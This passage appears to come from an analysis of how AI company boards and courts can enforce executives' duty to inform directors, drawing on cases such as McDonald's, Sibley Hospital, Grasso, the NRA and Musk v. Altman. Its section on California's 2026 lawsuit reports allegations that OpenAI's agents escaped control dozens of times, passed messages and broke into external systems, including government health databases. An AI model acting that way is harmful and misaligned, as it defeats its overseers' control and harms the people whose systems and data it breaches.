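If the SSC does not trust the evidence for a release, it can also withhold approval until someone else has repeated the tests. This power does not depend on anyone's loyalty. Even if employees threaten to leave over the decision, the SSC will still lack evidence it trusts.

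### Making dismissal credible

A board can legally dismiss a chief executive by a vote, but it needs the company to keep working afterwards. An AI company's value depends heavily on a few hundred researchers who can get jobs elsewhere, and on investors who supply its money and computing power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him within days.

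The threat of dismissal deters executives less if they expect the board's decision to be reversed. In an invented example, an executive who hides a test result has a 25% chance of being caught. If a dismissal has a 20% chance of lasting, the executive has a 5% chance of losing the job for good. If it has an 80% chance of lasting, that rises to 20%. A lesser penalty that always lasts would carry a 25% risk, so it can deter concealment better than a dismissal the board can't sustain.

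Employees and investors are sometimes right to resist the dismissal of a chief executive. A board can misjudge the evidence, and people who work with the chief executive every day may know things the directors don't. The board's best preparation is therefore a case that would persuade a sceptical employee. It should include at least one report that the inquiry has confirmed was false or missing, and the board should be able to explain the case in a paragraph on the day of the dismissal without exposing the witnesses.

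The board also needs a successor who has agreed to serve and is not the main witness. It should know which technical leaders would stay, and which contracts let an investor or supplier withdraw support if the chief executive leaves. It should also be ready to tell employees whether they can still sell their shares. If the facts are still unclear, the board can put the chief executive on leave during the inquiry, which is easier to undo than dismissal.

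It is difficult to do all this secretly. According to Toner, OpenAI's directors hid their plans because they feared what Altman would do, which is partly why the dismissal seemed so sudden. A board can avoid much of the problem by reviewing its emergency successor and the company's contracts every year, even when it suspects nobody, so that people will not take a review as a sign of trouble.

Under OpenAI's present structure, the SSC cannot dismiss the PBC's chief executive. It would have to persuade the PBC's board to do so, or persuade the Foundation's board to replace the PBC's directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would then be voting on their own PBC seats. Anthropic's trustees also cannot dismiss an executive and would have to act through the directors they elect. The SSC and the trustees should each agree in advance, with the directors they would have to rely on, what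 kind of concealment would justify a dismissal.

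## Who can enforce the duty in court, and what have such cases achieved?

Courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. Executives owe the duty to inform to the organisation they serve, so the organisation has the clearest standing. Its board can take away an executive's authority without going to court, but it needs a court to recover money that the executive will not return. Other people need a court when the board does nothing.

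### When the company itself sues

McDonald's used this right against its former chief executive, Steve Easterbrook. The board dismissed him in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee, which he said had never been physical. He denied any others, so the directors let him leave on generous terms and keep many shares. The next summer, a tip led investigators to photographs in his company email and to evidence of sexual relationships with three more employees. McDonald's sued him in Delaware for deceiving the board. He settled in December 2021 by returning shares and cash worth about $105 million.

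The company was in an unusually strong position. Its directors had made an expensive decision because of what Easterbrook told them, so the loss was easy to measure. He had also left, and nobody needed his cooperation any more.

A company rarely sues an executive who still runs it. The executive's colleagues hold much of the evidence, and a public complaint about a hidden test result would reveal to regulators and customers that the company had missed a danger. At OpenAI, the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC) would decide whether to sue Sam Altman, who is a member of that board. The OpenAI Foundation could sue the PBC for breaking the contracts between them, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also govern the PBC. It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may sue on its own authority.

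### Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf

In a derivative suit, a stockholder brings the company's claim because the board hasn't, and any money recovered goes to the company. The stockholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Delaware courts consider it futile only if at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially, for example because they depend on the executive or might be liable themselves.

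This rule makes it hard for stockholders to sue over concealment. If an executive deceived an independent board, the directors are victims and have no obvious reason to protect him, so the court will usually let them decide whether to sue. McDonald's stockholders lost their claim against the company's head of human resources for this reason. A stockholder has a better chance if most of the directors also knew about the problem, but then it is hard to argue that the executive hid it from them.

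Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. OpenAI is not listed, so the 2% threshold would apply, which is about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own that much, but very few others do. At Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, a small investment fund could meet the $2 million threshold.

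Keeping a test result from the board would breach an executive's ordinary duties as an officer, not the duty to balance interests, so section 367 probably would not apply to a suit about it. That would help Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special shares may count for little towards either of that section's ownership thresholds.

Investors also have little reason to sue over safety, since winning might delay a profitable product. The largest recoveries have come after disasters that hurt the company as well as the public. Blue Bell's stockholders settled for $60 million after the listeria outbreak. Boeing's stockholders settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

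Stockholders can also sue on their own behalf when they have personally suffered a loss. Suits over a pay proposal that John Haley allegedly hid from the board of Towers Watson settled for $75 million in federal court and $15 million in Delaware. Those suits worked because a low merger price had cost every stockholder money. If an executive hides a safety near miss from the board, stockholders have no comparable loss to claim.

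### What a charter can excuse

Delaware lets a company's charter protect its directors and officers from damages for carelessness. The legislature passed this provision, section 102(b)(7), in 1986, the year after the Trans Union directors lost *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, and extended it to officers in 2022. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate wrongdoing or an improper personal benefit, so it does not protect an executive who lied to the board.

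A company's charter can protect officers much less than directors. It can excuse a careless officer from claims that stockholders bring for themselves, typically over the price of a merger, but not from claims brought by the company or by a stockholder on its behalf. A failure to inform the board harms the company, so a charter will bar almost no claims about it.

Suppose a chief executive carelessly left a failed test out of the board papers for a model release, and the directors carelessly failed to notice the omission. If the model then caused an accident that cost the company $1 billion, the company's charter could protect the directors from paying damages, but not the chief executive. The plaintiff would still have to show that the chief executive was grossly negligent. Someone who holds both positions, as Altman does, is protected only for what he did as a director.

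The 2022 amendment also covers only certain senior posts, such as the chief executive, the finance chief and the chief legal officer. A head of safety may not be on the list and would then have no protection, even though more senior executives usually decide what the board sees.

### Who can sue for a charity?

A charity has no stockholders to bring a derivative suit, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to let directors bring one instead. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no stock sue on a company's behalf, partly because the stockholders could do so. That reason doesn't apply to a charity, so an SSC member who discovered a deception could ask the courts to make an exception.

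California gives a charity's directors and officers an explicit right to sue over misuse of its assets. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who has filed such a suit can continue it after losing her seat. Otherwise the colleagues she had accused could end the case by voting her off the board. This rule may not help directors of the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware charity.

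Donors generally cannot sue unless they can show that they attached enforceable conditions to the gift, since they no longer own the money they gave. The people a charity is meant to help have even less chance, because courts worry that anyone could harass a charity by claiming to be a beneficiary. OpenAI is supposed to benefit the whole world, so if all its beneficiaries could sue, everyone would have standing.

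Patients of Sibley Hospital, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., were a rare exception. They could sue because they had paid their hospital bills and argued that bad management had raised them.

### Sibley Hospital, 1974

For almost two decades, Sibley's administrator and treasurer made nearly all of its important decisions, and its trustees approved them. The trustees set up finance and investment committees in 1960, but neither met until 1971. That year the hospital had nearly $4 million available to invest and kept more than a third of it in checking accounts that paid no interest. Several trustees had positions at the banks that held its money.

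In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School*, the patients accused the trustees of conspiring to enrich those banks. Judge Gerhard Gesell found no conspiracy, but he held that the trustees had breached their duty to supervise, mainly by failing to ask for information they could easily have obtained. He added that a trustee with an interest in a deal must tell whoever approves it about that interest and about any important reason, which they may not know or appreciate, why the deal could be bad for the charity.

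Gesell awarded no damages and removed nobody, partly because the hospital had begun to reform itself. He ordered the board to adopt a written investment policy and the trustees to disclose their ties to financial firms. The hospital's auditors had to list its dealings with those firms every year, and for five years each new trustee had to read Gesell's ruling. These requirements gave later trustees information that earlier ones had lacked.

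### Richard Grasso and the New York Stock Exchange

An attorney general doesn't need a stake in a charity to sue over it, and can act when its board won't. New York's attorney general used this power in 2004 against Richard Grasso, who had run the New York Stock Exchange while it was a nonprofit. In August 2003 the exchange announced it was paying Grasso $139.5 million in accumulated savings and retirement benefits. It soon emerged that he was due another $48 million, which he agreed to give up. He resigned in September.

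The directors had approved his pay year after year, but part of it went into a retirement plan whose value grew automatically with his salary and bonuses. Although the directors were among the most senior people in American finance, many did not realise how large the total had become, because they had seen the yearly figures but not the running total.

In October 2006 the trial judge, Charles Ramos, ruled that Grasso had breached his duty by failing to make sure the directors knew the size of his benefits, and ordered him to return much of the money. The order would have cost him up to about $100 million. Grasso appealed, and in 2008 he won twice within a week.

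New York's highest court threw out four claims on June 25. The legislature had let the attorney general recover excessive pay only by proving fault, and the court held that he could not avoid that burden by relying on general legal principles. On July 1 an intermediate appeals court dismissed the remaining claims. It held that the attorney general no longer had a public interest to protect, because the exchange had merged with a for-profit company in 2006 and any money Grasso repaid would have gone to a business and its stockholders. New York did not appeal, and Grasso kept all of his pay.

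The conversion therefore ended a case about conduct entirely from the exchange's time as a nonprofit. This is one reason it mattered that OpenAI's nonprofit survived the 2025 restructuring. Attorneys general can still protect the Foundation, but an executive who hid something from the PBC's board could make Grasso's argument, because the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the PBC and most of the benefit from any money the executive repaid would go to private investors. But New York's rulings do not bind courts in Delaware or California, and both states' attorneys general kept a direct interest in the PBC's safety decisions in the restructuring agreements they negotiated.

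### The National Rifle Association

New York had more success against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered there as a nonprofit. In 2020, Attorney General Letitia James sued the NRA, its longtime leader Wayne LaPierre, and three other current or former executives. She alleged that LaPierre had charged the association for private flights and other luxuries, and had taken holidays on a contractor's yacht without disclosing them as conflicts of interest. The NRA's advertising agency billed it for some of the spending, which made that spending hard for directors to see.

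James asked the court to dissolve the NRA. Justice Joel Cohen refused in 2022 but let the claims against the individuals continue. In February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had cost the association $5.4 million, of which he had already repaid about $1 million and owed the rest. It found that misconduct by Wilson Phillips, the former treasurer, had cost $2 million. The jury also found that the general counsel, John Frazer, had breached his duties, but did not order him to pay anything.

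LaPierre had resigned just before the trial. That July, Cohen barred him from holding any paid office at the NRA for ten years but declined to appoint an outside monitor. The final judgment in December also required changes to how the NRA was run.

The money went back to the NRA, whose own board had mostly defended LaPierre. James won because bills, flight records and bank statements showed what LaPierre had spent, and jurors could understand them without expert knowledge. Even with such good records, the case took three and a half years to reach a verdict. Evidence that an executive understated a model's ability to deceive its testers would be much harder to present.

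### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018, sued it in federal court in August 2024. He started with 26 claims, according to a brief OpenAI filed shortly before the trial (OpenAI, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three that he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because, as a former director and donor, he had no standing to bring them.

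Musk therefore had to sue as a donor. After a ruling in March 2025, Fortune (2025) explained that his standing depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for a particular purpose. Musk said he had given on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI argued that the gifts had not created a trust and asked the judge to decide the point without a trial (OpenAI, 2025), but she refused. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she considered the evidence unclear. She also held that Musk could sue even though he had donated through an intermediary.

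Standing was still in dispute during the trial. Musk said a statute gave him a right to sue because OpenAI had solicited his donations, and the two sides filed briefs on whether it had, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

Two claims against OpenAI remained by the end, one for breach of charitable trust and one for unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both too late. The time limits were three years for the first claim and two for the second, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026). Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped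 in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the verdict.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the verdict "not a technical decision" but "a substantive one". The jurors did decide a question of fact, which was when Musk knew or should have known enough to sue. They made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Nor were they asked whether Altman had misled the directors in 2023. Even a victory for Musk would not have settled that question, because the testimony about Altman's dismissal was there to cast doubt on his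 integrity and his commitment to the mission.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal would concern only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

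The time limit would probably be less of an obstacle for a deceived board than it was for Musk. Delaware courts normally allow about three years for a claim of breach of fiduciary duty, but they can pause that period while a fiduciary hides the wrongdoing. HMG won its case against Lee Gray over sales made more than ten years before it sued. The period resumes once the directors have reason to suspect something, so a board that ignores a credible warning may lose the right to sue.

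Musk also struggled to settle on a remedy. In January 2026, by OpenAI's account, he wanted the nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. Three weeks before the trial, he instead asked for the gains to go to the nonprofit, and for the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman and undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI objected that this was a claim on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already said he could not bring. A donor may lack standing to seek money for a charity, but seeking it for himself would take money from the charity he says he is protecting.

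Musk got none of the remedies he sought, but the trial put on the public record much of the evidence about what OpenAI's board was told.

### What attorneys general can do at OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California do not face Musk's problems with standing. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations used its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to ask California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI and transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. Bonta negotiated the restructuring agreements instead.

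Those agreements give attorneys general more specific terms to enforce than general fiduciary law does. For example, the memorandum with California entitles Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, to certain safety information. If executives withheld it from him, Bonta could presumably sue OpenAI for breaking the memorandum without having to prove bad faith. Delaware's document is a statement of no objection rather than a contract, so Kathy Jennings might have to rely more on her general power over Delaware charities.

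The PBC must also publish a report each year on its progress towards the mission. The first is due soon after the restructuring's first anniversary in October 2026. Not For Private Gain called for it to explain how OpenAI had kept the SSC informed of safety incidents. The agreements do not clearly require that much detail, but an attorney general can ask for it.

Attorneys general can sometimes also ask a court to remove a director. In its brief against Musk, OpenAI pointed out that section 5223 of California's Corporations Code gives this right only to a director, a sufficient number of the charity's members or the attorney general. If Bonta tried to use that section, OpenAI could make the same objection, that it is a Delaware charity.

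Nobody can make an attorney general act, which weakens this kind of enforcement. The office has many other cases, and its holder usually has to win elections. A private settlement may also leave the public knowing little about what went wrong.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco's Superior Court on November 16, 2026, four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community.

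The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. According to the complaint, the company broke its internal policies, and its agents carried out several other attacks, including one on foreign government databases that held health information.

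*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Bonta wants an injunction, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the 80-odd times OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of its agents, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 between them. If it found that each defendant had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, they would owe $5 billion between them. California judges have wide discretion over such counts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation.

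OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models since the incident. It had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

That complaint is fair about the break-ins, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems. But it is not a defense to the allegation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. Bonta says the company responded to his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, he had not received the internal documents that would show what the directors knew, such as the SSC's minutes.

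The complaint's introduction accuses OpenAI of misleading its users, the public and regulators, but does not mention the SSC or accuse executives of misleading the board. Bonta also sued the Foundation as a wrongdoer. In a case about candor to the board, the Foundation would more naturally be a victim, because executives would have kept its safety committee from doing its job.

### Deceiving the public and deceiving directors

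Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving Floridians about the product's dangers. Unlike California, Florida also sued Altman personally. The state is seeking damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

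A state can win a case like this without proving anything about the board. Suppose executives had told the SSC in June about agents passing messages, while the company's website still described its tests as isolated. The public might have a claim for deception, even though the directors had the facts. Now suppose the company had published nothing about its tests, and executives had told the SSC that no agent had ever reached the internet. They would have breached their duty to the board, but no customer would have read a false statement.

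If executives gave directors a false report and the directors approved a public statement based on it, the company could be liable to the state even though the board had acted honestly. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a business can be liable for an unintentionally misleading statement. The board might then have a claim against the executives for the penalties.

Suits over public deception can still help a board, because they can force a company to produce internal documents. The warnings that Florida says OpenAI suppressed would be relevant to the duty of candor if they included anything directors should have seen. State officials can also press for information in other ways. After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of attorneys general called for the risky testing to stop until OpenAI could show it was safe, and for employees who report harmful conduct to be protected from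 retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### What a court can order

| Remedy | Who can usually seek it | What happened in practice | Value to a safety board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | The company, a stockholder on its behalf, or an attorney general for a charity | LaPierre had to compensate the NRA | Low if the company lost little |
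| Repayment of pay or profits | The same | Easterbrook returned about $105 million; Grasso kept everything | High as a deterrent |
| Removal or a ban | An attorney general, or in some cases the company | Cohen barred LaPierre for ten years | High, but slow |
| Ordered disclosure or new procedures | Any plaintiff with standing | Sibley's trustees had to disclose their ties to banks | High |
| Civil penalties | An attorney general | California's case against OpenAI is pending | Indirect, since the state gets the money |

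Damages are a poor remedy in safety cases because they compensate the company for its own loss. If an executive hides a near miss and nobody gets hurt, the company has no loss to recover. If the model later injures outsiders, they can sue the company for their injuries but cannot collect what the executive owes the company.

A court can order a disloyal executive to give up profits even when the company has lost nothing, as the Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Thorpe v. CERBCO* (1996). An executive who hid a test result to earn a $10 million launch bonus might have to return the bonus. The profit is harder to identify when the executive just owns shares that rose in value after the launch.

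Delaware courts seldom remove directors. Section 225(c) of the state's corporation statute lets a court remove a director after a criminal conviction connected with the director's duties or an earlier judgment that the director was disloyal. The court must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. A plaintiff would usually have to win two lawsuits, while the OpenAI Foundation can remove a PBC director by a vote.

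An order like the one at Sibley is closest to what a safety committee needs. A judge could require executives to send the SSC every serious incident report for five years and have an outside auditor check that they did. Judges are good at enforcing that kind of rule, but they would be much less willing to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI objected strongly when Musk asked for court supervision of its future products.

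Courts can also act quickly when they have to. After Musk tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter in July 2022, Delaware's Court of Chancery scheduled a trial for that October. A judge can also order a company to delay an action for a few weeks while the court hears the case. If executives tried to launch a model without the SSC's approval, the Foundation could ask for such an order within days, but it could not do so over a test result that nobody had told it about.
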